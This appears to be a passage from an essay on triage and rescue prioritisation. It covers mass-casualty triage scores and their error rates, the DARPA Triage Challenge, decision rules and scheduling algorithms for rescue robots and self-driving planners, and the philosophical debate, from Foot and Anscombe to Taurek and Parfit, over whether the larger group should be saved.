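3. A table gives the expected fall in the score for each half-hour without treatment, and so the fall in the probability of survival.
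4. A computer takes these figures, together with the number of ambulances and hospital places, and finds the order with the most expected survivors.

In an invented example, K, L and M are injured and one ambulance can take one of them every half-hour. Each cell shows the chance of survival if the ambulance takes that person at that time.

| Casualty | Score | Now | In 30 minutes | In 60 minutes |
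|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| L | 6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| M | 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

If the most endangered go first, the order is K, L, M and the expected number of survivors is 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.40. If those with the best chances go first, the order is M, L, K and the expected number is 0.90 + 0.40 + 0.10, also 1.40. The best of the six possible orders is L, M, K, with 0.60 + 0.85 + 0.10 = 1.55. L goes first because waiting reduces L's chances the most. Waiting half an hour reduces M's chances by only 0.05, and K's chances are poor at any time.

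Suppose a second ambulance arrives at the start, so that two people can leave at once and the third after half an hour. Taking L and M first would give 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.65, but taking K and L first gives 0.25 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 1.70. K, who was in effect expectant when there was one ambulance, has moved from last place to joint first with the same injuries. A fixed list of classes based only on the casualty's condition could not produce both rankings.

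A dispatcher can compare the possible orders for three people by hand, but ten people can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the method needs a computer. Someone must also collect the scores and track the ambulances, which may be difficult in the first minutes of a disaster, when responders most need a rule.

The figures for decline are the weakest part. Sacco and colleagues got them from a panel of experts, because doctors do not leave injured patients untreated to measure how fast they get worse. In simulations the method produced more expected survivors than START, but an optimiser cannot do worse than START if the same survival figures are used both to choose the order and to score the result. The independent evidence is for the score, which predicted death better than the other methods in Cross and Cicero's comparison. That supports the first two steps but does not test the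 rates of decline.

The last step also raises the same moral question as the avalanche protocol. Maximising expected survivors means adding up everyone's gains, so the program will let K's chance of survival fall from 0.25 to 0.10 whenever this raises the others' combined chances by even slightly more than 0.15.

### How often triage goes wrong

Over-triage means putting a casualty in a more urgent class than their condition warrants, and under-triage means putting them in a less urgent one. In *Does START Triage Work?*, Kahn, Schultz and colleagues (2009) measured both after a train crash. They obtained the records of 148 patients from 14 hospitals and worked out the class each patient should have had, based on the treatment they needed and whether a hospital admitted them.

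| Class | Patients tagged at the scene | Patients who belonged there |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 22 | 2 |
| Delayed | 68 | 26 |
| Minor | 58 | 120 |

Responders classed 66 patients correctly, over-triaged 79 and under-triaged 3, a level of under-triage that Kahn and colleagues describe as acceptable. Both patients who needed immediate care had red tags, and patients with red tags reached hospital a median of more than an hour before the others.

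A 100% detection rate based on two patients is weak evidence, because a method that catches only half of such cases would catch both of them a quarter of the time. We also can't tell from the records whether errors came from START itself or from mistakes in applying it, because some responders may have tagged people on instinct. The evidence of over-triage is stronger, since only two of the 22 red tags were right. If ambulances had taken the 22 in random order, each of those two patients would have had an average of ten less urgent people ahead of them.

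Later work found the opposite error, under-triage. McKee, Heffernan and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Accuracy of Mass Casualty Triage Systems When Used in an Adult Population*, applied four schemes to 125 adults at an emergency department and compared the results with a published standard. SALT was right for 52% of the patients and START for 36%. START under-triaged 57% and over-triaged 7%, while SALT under-triaged 26% and over-triaged 22%.

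The mix of patients explains some of the contrast with the train crash, where 81% belonged in the minor class. Nobody can under-triage a person who belongs in the lowest class, so most of the errors there had to be over-triage. The two studies also used different standards for the correct class. A percentage for "the accuracy of START" therefore means little without a description of the casualties and the standard. Franc, Kirkland and colleagues (2022) pooled the published studies in *METASTART* and found 73% correct, 14% over-triaged and 10% under-triaged, which they considered too inaccurate for a reliable disaster tool.

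Under-triage leads directly to deaths, because people who need help at once have to wait. Over-triage does harm by filling operating theatres and ambulances with people who could have waited. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties from Terrorist Bombings*, plotted ten bombings and found that the death rate among critically injured survivors rose closely with the rate of over-triage. Ten incidents can't show that one caused the other, since a chaotic response might produce both. Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007) tested the idea with a simulation in *Is Overtriage Associated with Increased Mortality?* and found that over-triage could be associated with higher or lower mortality, depending on the conditions they assumed. That seems right, because an unnecessary red tag does little harm when there are plenty of surgeons but can lead to a death when there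 is only one.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

Robots might improve triage by reaching people sooner and taking better measurements. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a three-year competition to test this. When DARPA (2025) announced the second year's results, the competition's programme manager, the physician Jeremy Pamplin, called current triage methods "time consuming and fragile". The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas.

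*DARPA Triage Challenge* (Pamplin, 2026) distinguishes primary from secondary triage. In primary triage, medical staff sort casualties by severity where the injury happened. Secondary triage covers resuscitation and life-saving treatment on the way to a trauma centre and after arrival. The drones and ground robots worked on primary triage. Actors and manikins played the injured, and no robot was allowed to touch them.

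DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) define the classes for the first assessment partly in minutes, so these classes measure urgency more directly than START does. A casualty with life-threatening bleeding needs help within 5 minutes, and one with a life-threatening airway or breathing injury needs it within 10. Non-urgent casualties, whether or not they can walk, should survive at least 25 minutes without treatment, and the remaining class is for the dead.

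A second scale ranks casualties for evacuation. Those who are alive but unresponsive come first, followed by those with abnormal alertness, then those who are alert but can't walk. The last group contains both those who can walk and the dead. Neither scale has an expectant class, for casualties who are not expected to survive, so someone with an unsurvivable head injury who is breathing but unresponsive would get the highest evacuation priority.

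The simulation largely removed the problem that an expectant class is meant to solve. Each casualty with a life-threatening injury had a preset time at which their condition became irreversible. Treatment counted as successful if a medic arrived early enough to give it, and it had no benefit after that time. The simulation is therefore a good test of search and speed, but it cannot show how a system would handle patients who would probably die even if treated.

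Teams first took separate tests in finding casualties, rapid triage, detailed assessment and measuring vital signs. In the rapid triage test, a correct class earned one point for every five seconds left in the run, and any wrong class lost half a point. The threshold formula used for false alarms implies that a system gains on average by reporting its best guess as soon as that guess has more than a one-third chance of being right, unless waiting would improve the chance. Marking a bleeding casualty as dead lost the same half point as marking a walking one as urgent, although in a real disaster the first mistake could kill somebody.

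The best four teams then worked with medics. The robots could search for ten minutes before the medics entered and the casualties began to deteriorate. DARPA combined five results in a weighted sum:

| Result | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties treated in time | 20% |
| Fast and accurate location | 25% |
| Fast and accurate first triage | 25% |
| Correct evacuation priorities | 15% |
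| Correct choice of casualties for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won and received $1.5 million. DARPA describes the category as "most lives saved", but treating casualties in time made up only a fifth of the basic score and did not count in the tie-break. A team could in principle have won after treating fewer people than its rival.

RoboScout combined its own drones with three robot dogs. Herschbach (2026), writing for the university, lists colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones among their sensors. The drones searched open ground while the dogs searched inside buildings and under vehicles. One camera on each dog estimated heart rate from slight colour changes in a casualty's face, and another measured breathing from chest movement. These details come from UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного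 агентства*, a Ukrainian summary of a report by the technology site Ars Technica.

According to UA.News, RoboScout and its medics found every casualty the organisers had placed, while a baseline group of medics without robots found about half. The semi-final scenarios were a market after a tornado, by day, and an attacked military base, at night. Each scenario allowed two medics and 25 minutes. The team also identified three casualties who seemed stable at first but were deteriorating from internal bleeding. Under START, such people could easily stay in the delayed class until somebody checked them again.

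The difference between all and half is large enough to take seriously. Some of it may be due to the ten-minute head start, though a real drone could have that advantage too if it reached the scene before the ambulance. Finding casualties is also only the first step towards saving them, and DARPA's list of winners has no figures for casualties treated. A few staged disasters are not enough to establish that teams of humans and machines do better than any alternative, though Herschbach reports that DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the event had "decisively proven" it.

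RoboScout used manual control for almost 40% of each run. The rules gave a 15-point bonus to any team whose robots were autonomous for at least 60% of the time, so the team seems to have used nearly all the manual control it could without losing the bonus. The manual control consisted of steering the robots and positioning their sensors. DARPA required the software to find casualties, assess them and assign their classes without human help, and team members were not allowed to confirm or reject a class that the system proposed.

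A more serious limitation is that the teams had trained their models mostly under simulated conditions. Pamplin said that the models still needed testing on data from real trauma patients, UA.News reports. Stage blood and acted gasping may look realistic enough to a medic who has seen hundreds of patients, but a model trained on actors may have learned to recognize make-up instead of injuries. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, a RoboScout engineer named Gaus says that robots will miss unusual cases absent from their training data and that some tasks are better left to people.

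These systems advise medics, who decide whom to treat. (Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, studies software that would make such decisions itself.) Tucker (2026) describes a RoboScout demonstration before the final, with two dozen victims of a staged motorway pile-up. Pins appeared on the medics' tablets, red for high need, yellow for lower need and black for dead, along with pictures and notes such as "not speaking or moving". The medic James Martin read them from the sideline and told his partner, "You go to 22, I'll go to 1." The two medics divided the casualties between themselves and changed their plans as they went.

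The advice still strongly influences who gets help. A medic who reaches a yellow casualty and finds heavy bleeding can correct the grade. But if the robots mark a living person black, the mistake may go unnoticed because nobody visits that person.

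## Rules for ranking people in danger

Triage schemes combine several priority rules, which makes it hard to see what each one contributes. The rules are easier to compare in the flooded underpass. Suppose only A, B and C are in the water. Their chances of death are the same as before, but they have different amounts of time left. The robot can attempt one rescue and would reach any of them in time.

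| Person | Chance of death if left | Rescue gain | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.25 | 3 |

### Four rules at the underpass

"Most endangered first" ranks people by their chance of death if left, so the robot goes to A. The best argument for this rule is that A has the worst prospects and therefore the first claim to help. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, develops a version of it for cars that will harm somebody whatever they do. He takes from the philosopher John Rawls the idea of self-interested people who agree on a rule from a fair bargaining position. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action. Leben assumes that the bargainers would then choose by maximin, which means picking the action whose lowest individual chance of survival is highest. At the underpass, A has the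 lowest chance whatever the robot does. That chance is 0.2 if the robot goes to A and 0.1 if it goes elsewhere, so maximin selects A.

The rule goes wrong when rescue hardly helps. If A's chance of death were 0.9 with or without an attempt, a robot that ranked people by danger alone would still go to A and waste its only attempt. Maximin avoids that mistake, because all three actions would then tie. But it would still send the robot to A for an improvement of one percentage point, although B could gain fifty. (If rescue always succeeds, the problem disappears, because each person's gain then equals their danger.)

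*Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) argues for rejecting Leben's proposal. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) also draws on Rawls, but uses a different principle, that nobody may justify disadvantages for the worst off by advantages for the better off. It isn't clear that this principle protects A, because if the robot goes to B, A is no worse off than if no robot had come.

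"Most urgent first" ranks people by how much time they have left, so the robot goes to C, who has the least time but is in the least danger of the three. Starting with the shortest deadline keeps the other rescues possible, because people with more time can wait. That is a good argument when the robot can go on to help the others, but it fails when the robot has only one attempt, because helping C adds 25 percentage points to C's chance of survival, while helping B would add 50 to B's.

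Under "greatest rescue gain", the robot goes to B. A fair bargaining position can support this rule too. Someone with an equal chance of being A, B or C has an overall chance of death of 0.57 if the robot goes to A, 0.43 if it goes to B and 0.52 if it goes to C. Leben reaches a different answer because his bargainers guard against the worst position instead of maximising their overall chance of survival. It is hard to see why they would give up a 50-percentage-point better chance of survival in B's position for a 10-point better chance in A's.

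The gain rule ignores how badly off people are. Suppose a rescue would lower one person's chance of death from 0.95 to 0.50 and another's from 0.50 to 0.04. The gains are 0.45 and 0.46, so the robot goes to the second person, although the first is almost twice as likely to die if left. The robot also can't measure gains precisely enough to justify a choice based on a difference of 0.01. If the errors in the two probabilities used to calculate a gain are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the gain has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

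A weighted mixture ranks people by a weighted sum of danger, gain and urgency. The designer must first convert the minutes left into an urgency score, for example 1 minus a tenth of the minutes. This gives A 0.1, B 0.4 and C 0.7.

| Weights on danger, gain and urgency | A | B | C | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.42 | B |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.37 | A |
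| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.53 | C |

The argument for a mixture is that danger, urgency and gain all matter, and that a small loss on one can be worth a large improvement on another. But as the table shows, the robot can go to any of the three people depending on the weights. The ranking also depends on the scale. If the designer subtracts a sixtieth of the minutes left instead of a tenth, the urgency scores become 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. With equal weights B still comes first, but A now ranks above C, even though nobody's situation has changed.

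Combining criteria can also hide odd priorities. *Hierarchical Integration of Model Predictive and Fuzzy Logic Control* (2022) describes a planner that decides where search-and-rescue robots look next. A table of rules combines the probability that a place contains a victim, the victim's likely state of health and how well the robot has already scanned the place. For a well-scanned place with a high probability of a victim, the table assigns high priority if the victim is stable but only medium priority if the victim is critical. The designers may have had a reason for this, or it may be a mistake. Somebody would probably have noticed it if the rules had applied one criterion at a time.

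### How a program applies strict precedence

The consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* uses strict precedence instead of a mixture. It has a precedence list of actors, such as "human, robot", and a severity map that assigns each outcome a score, again 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. The program then filters the robot's possible actions:

1. It simulates every action and records the outcome for each actor.
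2. For the first actor on the list, it adds up the severity scores that each action would produce.
3. It discards every action whose total is higher than the lowest total.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the next actor, using only the actions that remain, until it reaches the end of the list.

Suppose a person is walking toward a hole and a robot has three options, each with a danger score for her and for itself. It can stand still and let her fall (10 for her, 0 for itself), block her path from a safe spot (4 and 4), or block her path from the edge of the hole and fall in (4 and 10). The filter for the human rules out standing still, and the filter for the robot then rules out blocking her from the edge, so the robot blocks her from the safe spot. If that were impossible, the robot would sacrifice itself to reduce her score from 10 to 4.

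The rule therefore excludes any action that is bad for someone high on the list, however good it is for those lower down. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield point out that a weighted sum with suitable weights can produce the same behaviour. With one human, one robot and these three scores, any weight above 2.5 on the human is enough, because the smallest difference between two human scores is 4 and the largest between two robot scores is 10.

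The program adds up the scores within each type of actor, so minor harms to several humans can outweigh a serious harm to one. If one action leads to low-speed collisions with three people and another lets one person fall into the hole, the collisions score 12 and the fall scores 10, so the robot lets the person fall. Raising the score for a fall only increases the number of collisions needed to outweigh it. If a fall scored 1,000, it would take 251. Whether a rescuer should add up harms to different people at all is a separate moral question, but a designer who uses this program with "human" as a type is assuming that it should.

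Dennis, Fisher and Winfield note that the program also accepts an individual as a type with one member. If the designer lists the humans separately, the program no longer adds up their scores, but the result can be worse, because even the slightest harm to the first person on the list outranks the death of the second. Suppose the list is "Anna, Ben, robot", and the robot can either save Ben but cause a low-speed collision with Anna, or leave Anna untouched and let Ben fall. The filter for Anna discards the first action because its score of 4 is higher than the second action's 0, so Ben falls.

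A designer can avoid both results by ranking outcomes before people. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) offer a general method that sorts a robot's values into ranked sets and gives each set strict precedence over those below it. The first set could contain "Anna does not fall", "Ben does not fall" and so on, and the second the same list for collisions. The robot would then accept three collisions to prevent a fall and would not favour Anna. But it would also accept any number of collisions, however serious, to prevent one fall into a shallow hole.

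Grandi and colleagues give two ways of comparing plans within a set. In the first, a plan is better only if it satisfies every value the other plan does and at least one more. In the second, the plan that satisfies more values is better. If one plan saves only Anna and the other saves Ben and a third person, the first method cannot rank them, because neither plan saves everyone the other does. The second method ranks the plan that saves two people higher. The robot's own goals must also be ranked, and Grandi and colleagues suggest limiting how high a designer can rank them so that they don't override safety.

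Even with a better list, the 2015 program would still have some limits. It rates an outcome as equally bad in every context. It also looks only one action ahead, so a robot could choose a harmless action that leaves it with only harmful ones.

### What a proof can establish

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used a model checker to test whether their program followed its priorities. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes in which the human falls, the robot falls, the human hits something, or the robot hits something. The checker covered all 65,536 possible cases and proved that whenever the program selects an action in which the human falls, the human also falls under every other action. It also proved that if the robot falls under the selected action, then under every other action the robot falls too, or the human falls or hits something.

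This is much stronger than successful trials, which might have missed the one combination that exposes a bug. But this proof, like the one for the robot with the 1.5 m threshold, shows only that the program follows its own rules. If the designers had ranked the robot above the human, the checker could equally have proved that the robot always protects itself first. In a grid simulation of the hole experiment, the checker also confirmed that the robot saved either human whenever it detected the danger and had a safe path, though only one of the two humans ever fell in. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that the program must be given its priorities and cannot work them out itself.

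Asking the people affected to approve a list of priorities may not be enough, as a case in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) suggests. Dennis and Fisher programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, which, among other conditions, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Having the lights on scored −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe scored +10. When a fire broke out in the dark, the house was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. It did not, because having the lights on counted as a bad consequence and people needed light to leave. Each entry in the program looked sensible, so someone asked to approve it could easily have missed the problem.

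Dennis and Fisher recommend checking that the program follows its rules and that it gives the right answer in specific scenarios where people agree on one. In earlier work, they and their colleagues did this for an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. The aircraft ranked harm to people as worse than harm to animals, itself or property, and a model checker confirmed that it would land on an empty public road only when no empty field was available. For a rescue robot, the three collisions and the fall would make a good test, since most people would probably accept three bumps to prevent a serious fall. The method is less useful for choosing between A and B at the underpass, because people disagree about the right answer.

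### Weighing risks in a trajectory planner

Self-driving cars provide the most developed example of a weighted sum. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that repeatedly generates many possible paths for a car and calculates the risk each path creates for every road user. The same arithmetic works for a rescuer, although sharing out help is morally different from imposing risks.

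The planner defines a road user's risk *R* as the probability of a collision times the expected harm *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1. It estimates harm from speed, mass, angle and point of impact, and deliberately ignores age and gender. For each path it then calculates four costs:

| Principle | Symbol | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | J_B | The average of everyone's risk |
| Equality | J_E | The average difference in risk between two road users, over all pairs |
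| Worst-off | J_M | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
| Responsibility | J_R | The sum of each person's risk times their share of responsibility *r*, which is below 1 |

The total is

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where each *w* is a weight. (The last symbol follows the paper's text. The printed formula repeats J_B.) The responsibility term reduces the importance of risks to people who caused them, for instance by breaking traffic rules. But as printed it is a plain sum, whereas J_B is an average. With three road users, the risk of somebody with r = 0.5 would add a third of itself to the total and subtract half of itself, so the car would gain by endangering them. Geisslinger and colleagues explicitly want to prevent this, so they probably meant to divide J_R by the number of road users as well.

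The worst-off principle is not the same as Leben's, although both come from Rawls. Leben compares probabilities of survival, while the planner looks for the gravest possible harm and ignores its probability. Since a grave harm may be very unlikely, the exponent γ reduces its influence. At the underpass everybody faces death, so this cost is the same for all three choices. If we also leave out responsibility and weight total risk and equality equally, the planner's formula gives these costs:

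| Robot goes to | Average risk | Average difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.57 | 1.08 |

The robot goes to A, although going to B would prevent five times as many expected deaths, largely because a successful rescue would leave B much safer than A, which the equality term penalizes. More generally, if the person who is already safest becomes safer still and nobody else's risk changes, the average difference rises by twice as much as the average risk falls. With equal weights, this worsens the score, although it harms nobody. Philosophers raise the same problem, the levelling-down objection, against valuing equality for its own sake. A designer can avoid it here by giving equality less than half the weight of total risk.

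The planner also uses some strict precedence. It sorts paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and chooses only from the best level available. If no path is fully valid, it ignores comfort and travel time and minimises risk alone. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) also combines ranking with thresholds. It ranks traffic rules by importance but lets a designer accept a small risk of breaking one, such as a 0.001 probability of a collision. In its example, the best path depended on the chosen threshold and on whether the designer measured risk by the average, the worst case or something in between.

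Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights for all the principles. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car was about as safe as with the selfish planner, and the risks to others were significantly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, though these two groups remained at greater risk. The simulated accidents are less clear evidence, because the total harm to road users outside the car was similar with both planners. They attributed this partly to the small number of accidents.

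The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility principle. The test also can't show that equal weights are right. Geisslinger and colleagues offer them only as an example and want a social consensus to determine the actual weights. In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich, which developed the planner, reported that it had validated the software only in simulation and planned to test it on the road (TUM, 2023).

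In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) later used the same measure of risk to train a driving program to make good progress while keeping the total risk it created below a limit. The designer chooses the limit, and during training the program adjusts how heavily it weighs risk to stay within it. A limit is easier to discuss in public than a weight, because people can ask whether a given level of risk is tolerable. Li and Okhrin report that, on recorded data from real traffic, their system reduced risk compared with other methods without driving worse. However, the program estimated risks to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths they actually took, with some random noise added. A car on the road has to predict those paths, so the real risks could be higher.

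### Rescuing people one after another

All these methods choose a single action. A robot that can rescue several people in turn must also decide whom to help first. Suppose a man needs three minutes of rescue work and has four minutes left to live, while a woman needs five and has ten. If the robot helps him first, it finishes with him after three minutes and with her after eight, and both survive. If it helps her first, he dies a minute before it finishes with her.

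Here the robot should help the person with the earliest deadline first, a rule from the theory of scheduling jobs on machines. Menezes and Plaxton (2026), in *Moore's Greedy Algorithm for Minimizing the Number of Late Jobs*, set out the result behind it, known as Jackson's rule, which says that if any order meets all the deadlines, helping people in order of deadline does too. Suppose an order saves everyone, but somebody with a later deadline comes just before somebody with an earlier one. If the two are swapped, the person with the earlier deadline gets help sooner. The other person's rescue now ends when the second of the two rescues used to end, which was early enough for the earlier deadline and so for the later one. Repeating such swaps puts everybody in order of deadline without losing anyone.

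Earliest deadline first can do badly when the robot cannot save everyone. In an invented flood, four people need help:

| Person | Minutes of work needed | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 8 | 9 |
| Child | 3 | 10 |
| Cyclist | 4 | 11 |
| Passenger | 3 | 12 |

A robot that works through the list saves the driver after eight minutes and reaches everyone else too late. Even if it skips people it can no longer save, it rescues only the driver and the passenger. The Moore-Hodgson method finds a better plan by considering people in order of deadline and, each time the plan misses a deadline, dropping whoever needs the most work:

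1. It adds the driver, whose rescue would finish at 8 minutes, in time.
2. It adds the child, whose rescue would finish at 11 minutes, which is too late. It drops the driver, so the child's rescue now finishes at 3 minutes.
3. It adds the cyclist, finishing at 7 minutes.
4. It adds the passenger, finishing at 10 minutes.

The robot saves three people instead of two. No order could save all four, because rescuing them all takes 18 minutes and the last deadline is at minute 12. The method drops one person at a time, each time freeing as much time as possible for the others. Menezes and Plaxton also describe an alternative by Moore that considers the quickest rescues first and accepts each one that can still fit. Both methods save as many people as possible and, unlike a search through every order, are fast enough for very large numbers of casualties.

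The methods count rescues, so they can fail if one rescue saves several people. According to *Elements of Scheduling* (2020), Moore-Hodgson still works when some jobs matter more than others if a quicker job never matters less than a slower one. Suppose the driver is in a minibus with five passengers, and one eight-minute rescue would free all six. The method would still drop the minibus and save three people. A robot that rescued the minibus first and then the single passenger would save seven.

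Moore-Hodgson also assumes that people are certain to survive if rescued before their deadline and certain to die if not. The Sacco method uses survival chances that fall gradually, and how they fall can determine the best order. Liu and Hlynka examined this in *Scheduling a Rescue* (2018), after the rescue of twelve boys and their football coach from a flooded cave in Thailand. Early reports said that the rescuers brought out the strongest boys first, but later reports said they started with the weakest.

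In their first model, during each rescue, the survival chance of everyone still waiting falls by the same number of percentage points. With four people whose chances start at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 and fall by 0.1 each time, the expected number of survivors is 2.5 in any order. But the chance that all four survive is 15.1% if the weakest are rescued first and 12.6% if the strongest are. If some people are so weak that their chances would reach zero while they wait, going from strongest to weakest can save more people on average. With starting chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, this order saves an expected 1.6 people, compared with 1.4 for the reverse, but it has no chance of saving all four.

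In their second model, everyone loses the same proportion of their remaining chance. Waiting therefore lowers the strongest person's chance the most, since a 10% loss reduces a chance of 0.9 by 0.09 but a chance of 0.2 by only 0.02. Rescuing the strongest first saves the most people on average, while the chance of saving everyone is the same in any order. Liu and Hlynka admit that this conflicts with our sense of fairness. The result also depends on strong and weak people declining at the same rate. If a weak boy's chances fall faster than a strong one's, rescuing him first may well save the most people.

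### An assigned victim and others on the way

Rescuers often set out to help a particular person and come across others in danger. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, studied this in a simple simulation called Mini Search-and-Rescue. A vehicle moves around a 20-by-20 grid containing five victims, five hazard zones and a safe haven. A user assigns it one victim to rescue. The vehicle must pick up each victim within 45 time units of the start, can carry two at a time and considers a detour only for victims within five cells.

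Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared five programs in 1,000 random scenarios:

- The "amoral" program goes straight to the assigned victim.
- The "utilitarian" program also makes detours for other victims whenever this raises its utility score.
- The "deontic" program goes only for the assigned victim and avoids hazard zones.
- The "utilitarian-deontic" program makes detours but avoids hazard zones.
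- The "dutiful" program does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time, and makes at most one.

The utility score adds 100 for each victim delivered and 50 for each victim on board, then subtracts 100 for each death, along with the time taken and the exposure to hazards. The program calculates the score for the moment just after it would pick up the extra victim. A six-step detour adds 50 for that victim and subtracts 6 for the time. If the assigned victim dies ten steps later because of the detour, the calculation leaves that death out. A utilitarian who looked further ahead would count it. The study therefore shows the danger of looking only one pick-up ahead, but it is weaker evidence against utilitarian reasoning.

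In one version of the simulation, each step into a hazard zone took six time units instead of one. The dutiful program rescued the assigned victim in 81.2% of scenarios and the deontic program in 81.3%. The amoral program lost time in the hazards and rescued the assigned victim in 72.6%, and the utilitarian program had the lowest rate. The dutiful program rescued the most victims overall.

In the other version, crossing a hazard zone broke a rule but took no extra time. The amoral program now rescued every assigned victim, as expected, since no two cells are more than 38 steps apart. The utilitarian program rescued 63.3% of them, the utilitarian-deontic program 50.7% and the dutiful program 81.1%. The dutiful program also rescued more victims in total than the utilitarian-deontic one (an average of 1.54 compared with 1.36), so keeping its commitment to the assigned victim didn't reduce the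 number of people it saved.

The hazard zones cover at most a fifth of the grid, so the dutiful program seems to have missed 19% of its assigned victims mainly because they were inside these zones. When crossing a zone carries no penalty, the rule against entering leaves those victims behind and, in the simulation, protects nobody. In a real fire or flood, the rule might protect the vehicle and any victims already on board, but the people who most need rescue are also likely to be in the hazardous places.

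All the victims had the same deadline and would certainly survive if the vehicle picked them up in time and delivered them. The study therefore can't show how a robot should weigh an assignment against greater danger or a larger gain. The dutiful program gives the assigned victim strict precedence, so a robot following it would refuse any detour that would result in that victim's death, however many other people the detour could save.

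## Whether the larger group should be saved

A robot may be justified in leaving a larger group to die if it has a commitment to an assigned victim. Most people assume that a rescuer with no such commitment who can save either one stranger or five should save the five. Philosophers have found this hard to justify, and some deny it.

The usual test case comes from Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). A doctor has a small supply of a drug. One patient needs all of it to survive, and five others each need a fifth of it. Suppose that all six will certainly die without the drug and live with it, so that only the numbers differ. Foot thought the doctor should save the five.

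### Who could complain

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe felt "a curious disagreement about this". Anscombe (1967), in *Who is Wronged?*, a short reply printed directly after Foot's essay, argues as follows:

1. If the doctor leaves the drug unused, all the patients can complain, because it was there and they needed it.
2. If the doctor gives it all to the one, the five cannot make that complaint, because the drug went to somebody who needed it.
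3. The five have no other claim to the drug, so the doctor has wronged none of them.
4. If the doctor has wronged nobody, the doctor has done nothing wrong.

Anscombe accepts that "because they are more" is a good reason to help the five, but she denies that a rescuer acts badly merely by ignoring that reason. A rescuer who chose the rich over the poor out of contempt for the poor, however, would act badly.

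The last step is doubtful, because a choice can deserve criticism even if nobody was entitled to a different one. Parfit (1979), in *Correspondence*, imagines someone who could save either one stranger or five, but only by making a heroic sacrifice. Nobody could blame her for saving no one. Parfit suggests that she might still be open to criticism if she saved the one instead of the five for no reason. Similarly, a company with no duty to build a rescue robot might still deserve criticism for building one that ignored how many people it could save.

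### Whether losses add up

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) calls the patient who needs the whole dose David. He argues that if David owned the drug, he could take it without wronging the other five, and so another owner who likes David may give it to him. Taurek concludes that if liking David is enough to release the owner from saving the five, the duty to save them was weak at best.

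Taurek's other argument is about what a rescuer should care about. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five rather than one, because together the five are worth more to him. He doesn't think of people this way. A person's death matters to him because of what that person loses, and each of the five would lose exactly what David would lose, while nobody would lose five lives. He makes the same point about pain: "Suffering is not additive in this way." Many people's minor headaches do not give anyone a migraine. If he had no special concern for any of the six people, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an even chance, and he would do the same for fifty people against one.

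Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers both arguments. He says that David is permitted to save *himself*, but cannot pass this permission on to others. If others shared it, a bystander would be permitted to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, even if she could save the life without losing anything herself. Taurek accepts this consequence, but few other people would. Parfit also thinks that losing a friend would be a great loss to a rescuer, which could explain why she may save the friend. A robot has neither a life nor friends to lose, so on Parfit's view it could not use either excuse.

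Parfit's argument for adding up losses begins with a single life. A woman might reasonably think that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, although she would never feel all fifty at once. If it makes sense to add up her pain, it also makes sense to add up the pain of fifty people who have one headache each. There is more pain when more people are in pain, even though nobody feels the total.

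Taurek could reply that the total exists but has no moral importance. Parfit thinks this is probably Taurek's real view, and that it makes harm to one person just as bad as equal harm to any number of people. He can think of only one other person who held it, the writer C. S. Lewis. Parfit's argument about headaches does not refute this view, because it shows only that we can understand the total. But the view is much harder to believe than the reasons Taurek gives for it. Taurek also argues that if five deaths were worse than one, David would be morally at fault for preferring his own survival. Parfit replies that people may prefer the worse outcome when the better one would require too great a sacrifice from them.

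Taurek and Parfit also disagree about what equal concern requires. Taurek thinks it means giving each person the same chance, while Parfit thinks it means giving equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

### A rescue service that everyone pays for

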